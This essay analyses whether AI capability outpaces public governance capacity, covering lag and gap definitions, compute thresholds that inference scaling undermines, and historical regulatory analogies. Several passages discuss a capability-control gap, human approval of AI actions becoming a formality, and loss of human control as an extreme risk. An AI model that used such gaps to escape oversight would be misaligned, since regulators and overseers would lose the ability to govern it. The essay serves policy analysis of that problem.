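# The gap between the pace of AI and the capacity to govern it, and the part played by securitisation

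## What is the claim that AI is outpacing governance?

People who claim that artificial intelligence (AI) is outpacing governance mean that AI systems change faster than governments and international bodies learn to manage them, and that this gap becomes more dangerous as the systems become more capable. Governance here means all the ways people steer a technology, including laws, regulators, technical standards, treaties and the rules companies set for their own products. UN officials, think tanks and AI companies all make some version of the claim, often in a single sentence, but it contains several assertions that need different evidence.

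The claim appears in the title of a working paper, "Existential Gap: Digital/AI Acceleration and the Missing Global Governance Capacity", by Yves Tiberghien, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia (UBC), and two of his students, Danielle Luo and Panthea Pourmalek. A notice from the university's School of Public Policy and Global Affairs (SPPGA), UBC SPPGA's *Existential Gap*, describes the paper's subject as "the growing gap between disruptive technology and the human capacity to manage it". The paper was published by the Project for Peaceful Competition, a programme at King's College London, according to The Living Library's *Global Cooperation on Digital Governance and the Geoeconomics of New Technologies*. It probably dates from the early 2020s, since the school's list of its work with a Canadian think tank, UBC SPPGA's *Centre for International Governance Innovation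 (CIGI)*, places it beside an op-ed on Britain's then new Online Safety Bill. If so, the claim is older than the AI systems people now usually have in mind when they make it.

Luo and Pourmalek described the research in an interview with UBC Political Science. They read data protection rules in the United States, China, India and the European Union, in national law and in the data provisions of trade agreements. They also collected indicators of the digital economy's growth over about five years. They then built an index of how far present arrangements are from a functional global system, covering data governance, digital trade, AI, cybersecurity and other dimensions. The paper also distinguishes nine types of risk. They said AI "is just a part of the bigger picture". Much of their concern was that a handful of private firms in the United States hold the personal data of people across the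 world, that most governments can access very little of it, and that most people have no strong or modern legal protection for their own data.

The indicators and the index measure different things. Figures for the digital economy show how quickly people took up a technology, not how quickly it became more capable. An index of distance to a working system depends on what its makers count as working, and it can show a *growing* gap only if someone computes it for at least two dates. In this field, an "existential" risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. The harms that Luo and Pourmalek chose to talk about in the interview (monopoly over data, weak personal rights) are serious but not existential in that sense.

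The two of them did not mention securitisation either, the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. The closest they came was to hope that their research would help in "distancing the subject matter from geopolitically-charged narratives", which is close to wishing for the opposite of securitisation. They thought those narratives were relevant but could draw energy away from policymaking. Other people added the security element in today's version of the claim.

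### Four claims in one

Someone who says that AI is outpacing governance may be asserting any of four things.

The *speed claim* is that AI advances quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

The *scale claim* is that the possible harm is very large. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes a report on "extreme AI risks" such as biological threats, cyber escalation and loss of human control. It argues that some harms could be so catastrophic and irreversible that societies would have no chance to learn from the failure, though they have from most others.

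The *security claim* is that states increasingly treat AI as a matter of national or international security. OpenAI calls AI an emerging "distinct domain of geopolitical concern" alongside cybersecurity and outer space.

The *capacity claim* is that public bodies' ability to govern AI is growing too slowly to match what the technology requires. ORF, an Indian think tank, makes this claim about digital technology in general. It argues that the rules for big data, AI and platforms are a patchwork with large gaps, so platforms and a few jurisdictions set the rules for everyone else.

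People who hold one of these four views tend to hold the others, but none of them implies another. The speed claim could be true and the capacity claim false, either because regulators grow just as quickly or because existing law covers the new abilities. For example, a chatbot might write more convincing scam emails every month, but each email would still break the same fraud statute. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, the speed claim would become false, but governments would still face the systems already in use, and the concentration of data that worried Luo and Pourmalek would remain.

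The claim about scale is also independent of the related claims. AI could leave the authorities who deal with copyright or hiring years behind even if it never threatens anyone's survival. A technology capable of enormous harm can also advance slowly, which gives the authorities time to prepare, though they may not use it.

The security claim differs from the others because it concerns what governments do, not what AI does. A government's decision on whether to treat AI as a security matter need not reflect how great the danger is. In an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026), the contributors argue that the "AI race" framing gets its power less from being accurate than from being self-fulfilling. One of them, Verity Harding, accepts that nations will compete over AI but thinks it counterproductive to call the competition an arms race. Another, the historian of war Lawrence Freedman,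 shows how domestic pressure can lock states into competitions as firmly as geopolitical necessity does. If they are right, a rise in security measures shows how governments are behaving but is rather poor evidence of how dangerous AI is.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, combined these claims in a piece on AI leadership in 2028. It wrote that acceleration "makes policy action more urgent", and the action it chiefly had in view was to stop Chinese developers from evading export controls and from running "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its own model on a rival's outputs. This would let the United States and its allies lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic said would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety and governance. Anthropic was arguing from the speed of AI development to a security policy, but that speed does not settle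 whether the policy would make anyone better able to govern AI.

Another reason to keep the four claims separate is arithmetical. Someone who thinks each claim is 80 per cent likely to be true, and that the four are independent, should put the chance that all of them are true at only about 41 per cent. They are probably not independent (very fast progress makes very large harm somewhat more likely, for instance), so the right figure is likely to be higher, though it cannot exceed 80 per cent. Yet confidence in all four often seems to rest on evidence for whichever one is best supported.

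### What governance capacity consists of

Governance capacity is the ability of public bodies to notice a problem, decide what to do, put the decision into practice and enforce it. These stages depend on each other. A ministry that does not know what a new model can do cannot decide how to respond to it, and a parliament that passes a strict law but funds no inspectors cannot enforce it. Strength at one stage therefore does little to make up for weakness at another, so counting laws or strategies is a poor way to measure governance capacity.

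Rules based on training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model, illustrate the stages. Some current rules use this measure to determine which developers must meet risk management requirements. Somebody first had to notice that models trained with more compute tended to be more capable. Legislators or officials then had to choose a threshold, an agency had to find out which models exceeded it, and someone had to be able to penalise developers who ignored the requirements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to a difficulty that arises even if all of this goes well. Developers can now also improve a model's performance by using more compute when it answers a question, so a model below the threshold may do what only models above it could do before. The regulator is then less able to do its job, even with the same staff and powers, until somebody notices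 the change and the process starts again.

Evidence from governments' own use of digital technology suggests that the process often breaks down after a decision is made. The OECD's *Digital governments at a turning point* finds real progress in strategies, frameworks and enabling conditions, but much less in applying them consistently. This is only an analogy, because the findings concern how governments run their services rather than how they regulate AI companies, but it would be surprising if the same administrations were much better at regulating AI, which is a newer and harder task. In many countries the process breaks down earlier. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026), a study of cybersecurity capacity in the Global South, cites a 2024 UN survey in which very few countries had any regulatory framework for the ethical use of AI in public administration. It also reports that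 recent scholarship divides the shortage into four kinds: infrastructure and access, technical talent, a meaningful part in global negotiations, and the institutional means to enforce international norms at home. These are mostly resources that the stages depend on. A state without technical staff will be slow to notice problems and will send weaker negotiators to the meetings where others decide on the rules.

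Companies' own rules are a form of governance, but they do not add to governance capacity as defined here, because companies are not public bodies. A developer that tests its models carefully may leave the state less work, but it does not make the state better at that work, and it can stop testing later.

### The gap and the lag

The governance gap is the difference between the capacity needed to govern a technology at a given time and the capacity that exists. It is distinct from the governance lag, which is the time between the appearance of a problem and an enforced response to it.

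A related formula appears in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which defines a "capability-control gap" as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does. The gap widens whenever the first quantity grows faster than the second. The formula is schematic, since nobody has a common unit for the two, and it comes with a warning that applies to the whole debate: a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, and a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe.

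The governance gap differs from the capability-control gap in two respects. First, it counts only public capacity, so better safeguards inside companies could narrow the capability-control gap without changing public capacity. Second, it compares existing capacity, K(t), with the capacity that AI *requires*, R(t), rather than with AI's raw capability. The gap is therefore R(t) − K(t), and a gap of zero means that existing capacity is just enough. If R rises from 10 to 12 while K rises from 14 to 15, the margin shrinks but governance is still adequate. If R is 20 and K is 10 in both years, the gap does not widen, but governance is inadequate throughout. A drawback of this definition is that R depends on how much risk a society is willing to accept, which is as much a political judgement as a technical one.

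*Why AI governance is a marathon*, a UN University (UNU) article on the views of Ji Weidong, co-chair of the university's Global AI Network, includes the heading "The Governance Gap Is Growing Faster Than the Technology". The same arithmetic shows that this is possible. If R doubles from 10 to 20 while K stays at 5, the gap triples from 5 to 15. Showing that this has happened would require measurements of both quantities.

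The gap between the capacity institutions have and the capacity they need can grow even when the lag does not. If existing capacity K always equals the capacity R that was needed L years earlier, so that K(t) = R(t − L), and R doubles every d years, then institutions have a fraction 2^(−L/d) of the capacity they need. With a two-year lag, that is about 71 per cent if the requirement doubles every four years, but 25 per cent if it doubles every year. In the second case, the absolute shortfall also doubles every year, even though government has not become slower. How fast the requirement really grows is unknown, and there is no reason to assume that it grows at the same rate as AI capability. A long lag may also do no harm if the problem is minor or if the need for capacity hardly changes while officials work on it.

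*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) uses the term "governance latency" for the delay between the emergence of a structural misalignment and the capacity of institutions to respond effectively. This is close to the lag, but latency ends once institutions are able to respond, while the lag continues until they have responded and enforced the response. An authority that holds the necessary powers for three years before it first uses them has a short latency and a long lag. A third term, the "pacing problem", refers to the tendency of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern. *The Moral Check* (2026) traces this idea to work by Collingridge in 1980 and by Marchant and colleagues in 2011.

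The phrase "AI gap" is also commonly used to mean inequality between countries, which can cause confusion. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, is about this inequality, with advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities concentrated mainly in the United States and China. Closing that gap would not necessarily close the governance gap. If every country had its own powerful models and none could regulate them, the governance gap would probably grow.

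### Who makes the claim, and who doubts it

The most official statement of the claim comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel said that AI capabilities are accelerating faster than any government's ability to understand, test or regulate them, and that the research lawmakers would need is also lagging (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*). Chatham House researchers and the AI companies themselves, as the Anthropic passage illustrates, also call for action before it is too late, but they disagree on what to do.

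Doubters reject different parts of the claim. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the scale claim. According to the summary that Aalborg University gives its students, they argue that AI is "normal" and not existential. Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, objects to how others use the speed claim. He writes that the case for radical action often treats one contestable forecast as settled and then concludes that ordinary rules are a luxury. One can accept his point and still think that governments have too little capacity, because a government that is unsure how fast AI will move has more need of people who can notice what AI is doing.

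A third disagreement, among people who accept that governance is falling short, is about the cause. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that international AI governance has failed because of the political economy of AI, in which the leading states put national advantage before cooperation, rather than because of a lack of foresight. On that view, slower technological progress would give those states more time to cooperate, but they have little wish to use it.

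## Why would institutions fall behind a fast technology?

The usual explanation for slow-growing public capacity is the pacing problem, in which law changes more slowly than technology. The legal scholar Gary Marchant set it out in 2011, in a book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) recounts that he wrote of "successive waves of technical change", including robotics and biotechnology. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach, who later worked with Marchant, concedes in *The Bridge* (2018) that "there has always been a pacing problem", so slow law alone cannot explain why the problem should be worse now. Either technology has sped up, institutions have slowed down, or the same delay does more harm than it used to.

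### Too early to know, too late to change

While a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops but does not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is difficult. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and scholars now call it the Collingridge dilemma.

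Regulators have a decent reason to wait while a technology is new. Karanai Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, points out that solid evidence of a technology's risks arrives only once many people use it, and that a regulator who writes rules for every promising novelty will waste much of the effort on ones that never catch on.

With AI, waiting may yield less knowledge than usual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the result an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Testing before release does not resolve this dilemma. In one study the report cites, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories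 or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts, so a regulator who saw only the scores would have missed the difference.

Waiting leads to a loss of control in Collingridge's version, and to harm from the technology in the evidence dilemma. Both problems are worse when the technology changes quickly. If a good study of a model takes eighteen months and developers replace the model after six, few people will still be using the model by the time a regulator can read the study.

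Rapid adoption also shortens the period in which change is easy. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months, according to Verfassungsblog. Some companies exploit this. Karanai Margan describes "regulatory entrepreneurs", who enter a business where the law is unclear or hostile, grow until a ban would anger too many people, and then turn their customers into a lobby. The tactic is nicknamed "Travis's law", after Travis Kalanick, the former head of Uber.

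AI developers could end up in the same position without planning to. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education. Fixing a fault after release therefore disrupts many services at once. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are an extreme case. Nobody can recall them, so they reach Collingridge's late stage on the day of release.

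If a technology's effects become clear in year five and the technology becomes hard to change in year eight, a competent government has three years to act. If faster adoption makes the technology hard to change by year two, the government won't know enough to act while change is still easy, however efficient its parliament is.

### Slow procedure and borrowed expertise

Legislatures are slow partly by design. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) notes that political thinkers regard stable law as a condition of due process and legal certainty. It says policymakers often leave a law unchanged for five or ten years, or permanently. Agencies are also slow. Under the American notice-and-comment procedure, officials can spend months or years on a draft before the public sees it, and they must then consider the comments. When a technology is used in medicine, banking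 and transport at once, governments must also decide which agency should write the rule.

Slower procedure is sometimes better, though. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. The Council and Parliament added a chapter on it during the negotiations (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). Reuel and Undheim observe that legislators could make this change only because the text was still open. If the law had been passed within a year, it would have largely missed general-purpose AI, which is now at the centre of the debate.

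A shortage of expertise is harder to fix than slow procedure, because the firms that governments want to regulate employ most of the people who understand the newest models. Reuel and Undheim attribute this to the cost of computing, which academics often cannot afford, and add that expert knowledge can go out of date within months. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so independent researchers cannot repeat the work to check it. Companies also use internal systems more capable than those they sell, and they disclose little about their training data, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security. Regulators therefore depend on the companies they regulate for the facts and often for help in interpreting them.

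### How a compute threshold goes stale

Rules tied to a technical detail, such as training-compute thresholds, can fail even when the legislature acts in time. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares these thresholds with Britain's emerging approach and finds that none of the three attaches any duty to inference, the computing a model does when somebody uses it.

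A model can use more inference by producing many answers and keeping the best, or by reasoning at length before it replies. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for how much this adds:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference,

where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten and pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training. Take a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. If its user multiplies the inference compute by 10,000, the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. That is a hundred times the EU threshold, although the law still counts the model as being below it. Merely to match a model at the threshold would take about 27 times the usual inference compute. The factor of 0.7 is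 rough. The studies behind it found that ten times more inference is often worth between 0.5 and 1 order of magnitude of pre-training, so the multiple could be anywhere from 10 to 100.

Ord acknowledges that extra inference helps most with problems that reward methodical reasoning, such as mathematics and programming, so a model may perform above the threshold on some tasks and below it on others. When he wrote, many techniques also stopped helping after a certain point, although OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

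Regulators could count inference compute as well, but whether a model crossed the threshold would then depend on how each customer used it, whereas the present rules try to identify dangerous models before anybody uses them. Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference, but admits that this would leave fewer clear-cut boundaries. Ansari instead examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI at the point of use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari rates none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Monitoring individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does.

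The European threshold may not stay stale, however. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can designate a model by decision if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models that qualify. Reuel and Undheim were therefore wrong to complain that the final text had no provisions for updating the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), treat compute as an initial filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Missing some models at that stage does limited damage if someone checks the models below the threshold. Both of the Commission's powers depend on officials finding out that such a model can do more than its training compute suggests, and they may have to learn this from its developer.

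### Is there really a general lag?

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to describing law and technology as being in a race. That description treats each as a single thing at a measurable stage of progress, and she found nothing in the literature to justify this. She argues that some new technologies make new conduct possible, which creates four kinds of legal problem. Society may need a special law to ban, restrict or encourage the conduct. People may be unsure how existing rules apply to it. A rule may cover too much or too little because its drafters did not have the technology in mind. A rule may also be obsolete, perhaps because the facts that justified it have changed.

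The delay varies so much across her examples that it makes little sense to average them into a single figure for the law's lag behind technology. American courts once admitted business records without their author's testimony only if they were original entries or first permanent copies. Computer print-outs failed this test because computers constantly overwrite their records, and many judges simply changed the rule. A California statute of 1872 presumed that a husband who lived with his wife was the father of her child unless he was impotent. Courts used blood tests in paternity suits from the 1930s, but the statute did not let a husband rely on them until 1980.

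This is a strong objection to loose claims that AI is outpacing the law. Anyone who makes such a claim should name the rule and say what is wrong with it. The compute threshold, for example, covers too little. But Bennett Moses accepts that the metaphor of a struggle to catch up contains "an important insight", and she sets aside technologies that affect the law only through their cumulative social and economic effects. Many worries about AI, such as the loss of jobs, concern such effects. Her argument also leaves room for a lag caused by congestion. If one technology creates all four kinds of problem in dozens of fields at once, officials and courts may solve each problem at their normal speed and still have a growing backlog.

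Other critics say the law needed for AI mostly exists already. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) finds a recurring pattern, from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, in which wonder gives way to fear and then to legislation. It argues that the new statutes protect incumbents, discourage experiments and replace long-standing principles with brittle special rules, when general common law principles would have been enough. Fairfield's *Runaway Technology* likewise argues that law can keep up with technology and is often far ahead of it. The compute threshold is a fair example of a brittle special rule, and these critics are probably right much of the time about fraud, defamation and defective products.

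The case for relying on liability is weaker where a harm is hard to trace or impossible to undo. A court usually needs an injured party and a defendant who can pay. Bengio and colleagues report that it is unclear whether existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI, because responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users, and outsiders often cannot see how a developer managed the risks. Damages are also of little use after a catastrophe that leaves no solvent defendant or no functioning court.

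Delay may also be a political choice. The American threshold ended because a government revoked it, not because it had gone out of date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that, among other things, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Parliament and Council had both adopted them by the end of June 2026, about seven months later, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. The original Act took more than three years. A short set of amendments is easier to pass than a whole new law, but the episode shows that the same institutions can move quickly when they want to. The postponement was partly political, because companies complained that the duties were too complex, and partly due to a lack of capacity, because member states had been late in designating authorities and the technical standards were not ready. Governments may also hold back because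 they fear rivals, and a faster procedure would not remove that fear.

### Two quick responses

Institutions have sometimes reacted quickly to a new technology or a newly discovered danger. A standard example is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Chander's *Future-Proofing Law* introduces a law symposium subtitled "From rDNA to Robots". Scientists first joined DNA this way in the early 1970s. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments, and researchers largely did so. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that matched the required containment to the estimated danger.

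The NIH regulated recombinant DNA research quickly because the scientists who understood the technique raised the alarm themselves, few laboratories used it, and there was little industry or public demand to protect it. The NIH also funded much of the research, so it could make compliance a condition of its grants without a new statute. Because the guidelines depended on grants, they did not bind private companies, and every bill in Congress to extend them failed. The NIH relaxed its rules when the danger proved smaller than many had feared.

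Governments' response to ozone loss looks fast or slow depending on which dates are compared. In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica, and 28 months later, in September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. But Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and the Protocol entered into force only in 1989, so a binding global limit came more than fourteen years after the first warning.

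Much of the later speed came from earlier work, including a framework treaty that governments had signed in Vienna two months before the Antarctic paper appeared. A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits as substitutes looked feasible. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, which made staying out costly. CFCs had been in use since the 1930s and were not changing. The Protocol is good evidence that states can act before the science is fully settled, but weak evidence of whether they can keep up with a technology that improves while they negotiate.

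AI shares some of these conditions. The cost of training keeps the number of frontier developers small, and many experts have issued warnings. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, but no leading developer stopped. The letter asked companies to give up a commercial lead, whereas Berg's group had asked for restraint in experiments that its own members might have run. No public funder has the influence over those companies that the NIH had over laboratories. AI developers also cannot switch to a harmless substitute, as refrigerator makers could, and AI's risks do not come from one substance that inspectors can measure. The condition AI most clearly shares with both cases is a small number of key producers. This lets governments focus pressure on a few companies, but it doesn't give those companies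 a reason to welcome it.

### What faster rules cost

Both responses also allowed for revision. The NIH could change its guidelines without Congress, and members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on substances already listed without ratifying a new treaty. Advocates of *adaptive* governance want AI rules to be similarly easy to revise. Reuel and Undheim describe adaptive governance as fast, dynamic and open to many participants, with binding minimum standards that officials revise as they learn. They also warn that it can lead to shallow rules, weak oversight, uncertainty for firms, and capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

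Delegated rules let an agency or executive amend the details of a law without a full legislative process. In the EU, delegated acts can change only a law's "non-essential elements". Elected politicians no longer actively decide on each change, but Parliament and the Council can each object before an act takes effect, and either can withdraw the delegated power, so Verfassungsblog considers democratic control intact. That seems right on paper, but the safeguard requires politicians to understand a technical amendment well enough to object in time. Firms may also have to plan around a threshold that could change.

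A review clause requires someone to re-examine a rule by a set date, and a sunset clause ends the rule unless the legislature renews it. A review takes few resources, but politicians can ignore its findings. A sunset clause is harder to ignore, but it lets opponents end a rule just by blocking its renewal. Companies may also decline to invest in complying with a rule that might expire in three years.

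In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms try a product under temporary rules and supervision. Enow's *The 30-Day problem* suggests that lessons from such trials could inform permanent legislation. The regulator gains evidence, which directly addresses the information problem. But firms outside the sandbox may reasonably complain of unequal treatment, and a small supervised trial may reveal little about a product that millions will use.

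Soft law, such as voluntary standards and codes, does not need a legislature's approval and can change within weeks. But it is not enforceable, and it may never have been voted on. Reuel and Undheim think it is a useful test bed for binding rules but is not enough on its own.

Legislators can also try to write a rule broad enough to survive new inventions, but Bennett Moses shows the drawbacks with an example about cars. A law that requires a particular braking system goes out of date when a better one appears. A law that sets a maximum stopping distance lasts longer, but it would still be unfair to a car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. A law that requires everyone to preserve human life would never go out of date, but it would give a car manufacturer almost no guidance.

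Most of these remedies shorten procedure or make rules easier to change, but they do much less about missing knowledge or entrenched users. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* therefore asks for both more flexible procedures and much deeper technical expertise inside government. Without that expertise, an agency that can change a rule in a month may still not know that the rule needs changing, or may have to ask the firms it regulates what the new rule should be.

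## What would count as evidence that governance is keeping up?

The pacing problem explains how institutions could fall behind AI, but showing that they have requires evidence of what governments can do and what they have done. It helps to decide in advance which evidence would count. Otherwise, some people will take a new law as proof that governments are coping, and others as proof that they are panicking.

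### Why nobody can plot the gap

The two quantities in the capability-control gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), have no common unit, so an analyst cannot simply plot the gap as a line on a chart. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that rescaling two unrelated indexes to run from 0 to 1 does not make them comparable.

Whether capability or control pulls ahead can depend on the scale the analyst chooses. Suppose that in one year AI systems go from completing one-hour tasks to completing four-hour tasks, while a regulator goes from 20 technical staff to 60. If a score of 1 means a 40-hour task for capability and 100 staff for control, capability rises from 0.025 to 0.1 and control from 0.2 to 0.6, so control pulls ahead. If a score of 1 means a five-hour task instead, capability rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and pulls ahead, even though the AI systems and the regulator are the same.

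For the same reason, a statement such as "governments have made 20 per cent of the adaptation that AI requires" is acceptable only if whoever makes it can say what they counted and how. If a list contains ten measures that a well-governed world would have, and governments have taken three, the score is 30 per cent. Splitting one of the missing measures into five smaller ones lowers the score to three out of fourteen, or 21 per cent, even though governments have done just as much as before. The percentage has no meaning apart from the list, but it can still be used to compare two dates if the list stays fixed.

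Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not show whether control is adequate. If a company replaces an AI system with a more capable one that can still read only one folder and send nothing out, the gap widens, but the old restrictions may be enough.

A person who approves an AI system's actions needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. If they have to approve hundreds of actions an hour, their approval is a formality and will remain one if nothing changes. Even if the gap between AI and governance narrows, oversight can still be inadequate.

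An assessor needs a standard of adequacy for each danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends separate requirements for different kinds of failure, because an overall score can hide a gap in one area. A government that hires fifty specialists in deepfakes and none in biological misuse raises its overall score but remains just as exposed to an engineered pathogen.

### Four parts of the lag

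Time has an ordinary unit, so the governance lag is easier to measure than the gap. It has four parts, which match the stages of governance capacity:

L = t_notice + t_decide + t_apply + t_enforce.

The delay between a problem and its enforced remedy can be divided into four periods. The first runs from the appearance of the problem until officials know about it, and the second from then until they adopt a response. The third lasts until the response binds anyone, including transition periods and the time it takes to appoint an authority. The fourth lasts until somebody who breaks the rule faces a consequence.

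The time between passing a law and applying it can differ greatly, even between laws that look alike on paper. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes two American state laws. Texas passed its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in June 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Colorado's governor signed an act against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, but in 2025 the legislature pushed key compliance dates back to mid-2026. A comparison of signing dates alone would have put Colorado more than a year ahead, even though its key requirements were set to apply months after the Texas law took effect.

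When an existing law covers a new abuse, as a fraud statute covers AI-written scams, no new rule has to be decided on or applied, so the lag is only the time it takes to notice the abuse and enforce the law.

Now suppose that the whole lag is 18 months. A capability that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(18/d) in that time:

| Doubling time | Growth during an 18-month lag | Lag that would hold growth to about 3-fold |
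|---|---|---|
| 4 months | about 23-fold | 6 months |
| 7 months | about 6-fold | 10.5 months |
| 12 months | about 3-fold | 18 months |

Doubling times of four and seven months are close to published estimates for AI systems' time horizon, and twelve months is a slower rate for comparison. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At the fastest rate, a government that cuts three months from its lag faces about 13-fold growth instead of 23-fold. That is a large reduction for a modest reform, but the three months have to come from a part of the lag that lasts at least that long. If officials take nine months to notice problems and two to decide, a faster parliament can save at most two months.

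A 23-fold growth in capability does not mean a 23-fold growth in danger. Being able to work on a task for 23 times as long does not in itself give a system more permissions, make it more reliable or give it harmful goals. The International AI Safety Report and other assessments measure biological risk partly by "uplift", the extra help that AI gives a person beyond what ordinary tools provide. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the AI with people who do not. Better answers to questions about biology do not show that anyone could carry out the work in a laboratory.

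Danger may also rise in sudden steps rather than steadily with capability. A system that can complete nine of the ten stages of an attack might be a nuisance, and a small improvement that lets it complete the tenth might make it disastrous. A huge improvement in writing contracts might not affect security at all. So the multiplication shows how outdated officials' understanding of the technology may be by the time they enforce a rule, but not how much the danger has grown.

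*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that control can weaken even when capability stays the same, because people may discover that they never tested a system under the conditions in which customers use it. It defines the untested part as the relevant behaviours that evaluators have not adequately characterised. Nobody can list all of these, because nobody knows every relevant behaviour, but evaluators can at least record which tools, permissions and users their tests covered.

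### Six indicators

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* proposes evaluating large AI infrastructures for "governance latency", along with lock-in, concentration and other properties, but it presents its propositions as conceptual and does not measure these properties. The indicators below are cruder, but an outsider could find evidence on most of them in budgets, statutes and official records.

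| Indicator | Result that would support the claim that governance is falling behind | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and money | Specialist posts and budgets stay flat, or stand vacant, while the work grows | Specialist staff grow at least as fast as the work, and they stay |
| Legal powers | No authority can demand documents, order a correction or stop a release | A named authority can do these things now |
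| Access to models before release | Officials first see a model when the public does, or only if the developer agrees | Officials test by right, early enough for the results to affect the release |
| Powers used | Known breaches bring no order, penalty or correction | Authorities act on breaches, and companies change what they do |
| Time from incident to official knowledge | Officials learn late, or from the press | Officials learn within days, through a reporting duty or their own monitoring |
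| Harm avoided | Similar incidents recur after the response, as often and as badly | Incidents become rarer or milder than in comparable places without the response |

Staff, money and legal powers are the easiest evidence to look up but the weakest, because a government can have all three and do nothing with them. They are better evidence that governance is falling behind than that it is keeping up. An agency with no engineers almost certainly cannot inspect a frontier model, while one with a hundred may or may not be inspecting any. Staff numbers also have to be compared with the workload. An agency that doubles a team of ten is still falling behind if the number of models it must examine has quadrupled.

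Two better measures are officials' access to AI systems before release and the time they take to learn of incidents, since both bear on whether officials know what they are governing. But access on the developer's terms can end when the developer finds it inconvenient. And the average time to learn of incidents leaves out the worst failures, the incidents that nobody in government ever heard of.

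If records show that a regulator has never fined anyone, the regulator may be inattentive, or the companies it oversees may be obeying the rules. Records of what happened after each known breach are more useful.

The purpose of governance is to prevent harm, but prevented harm is the hardest of the six to establish because it requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. For frequent harms such as fraud, researchers can compare places or periods with and without a measure, but they cannot do this for catastrophes. A decade without an AI catastrophe could be due to good governance, luck, or a danger that was always small. Near misses and rehearsed emergencies can provide some of the missing evidence.

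### What counts of laws leave out

The most common statistics on AI governance are counts of laws. According to Stanford HAI, Group of Twenty (G20) countries had no AI-related laws on record in 2016 and passed 11 in 2025. From 2016 to 2025, the United States passed 25, South Korea 17 and China one. American state legislatures passed fewer than ten in 2020 and 150 in 2025.

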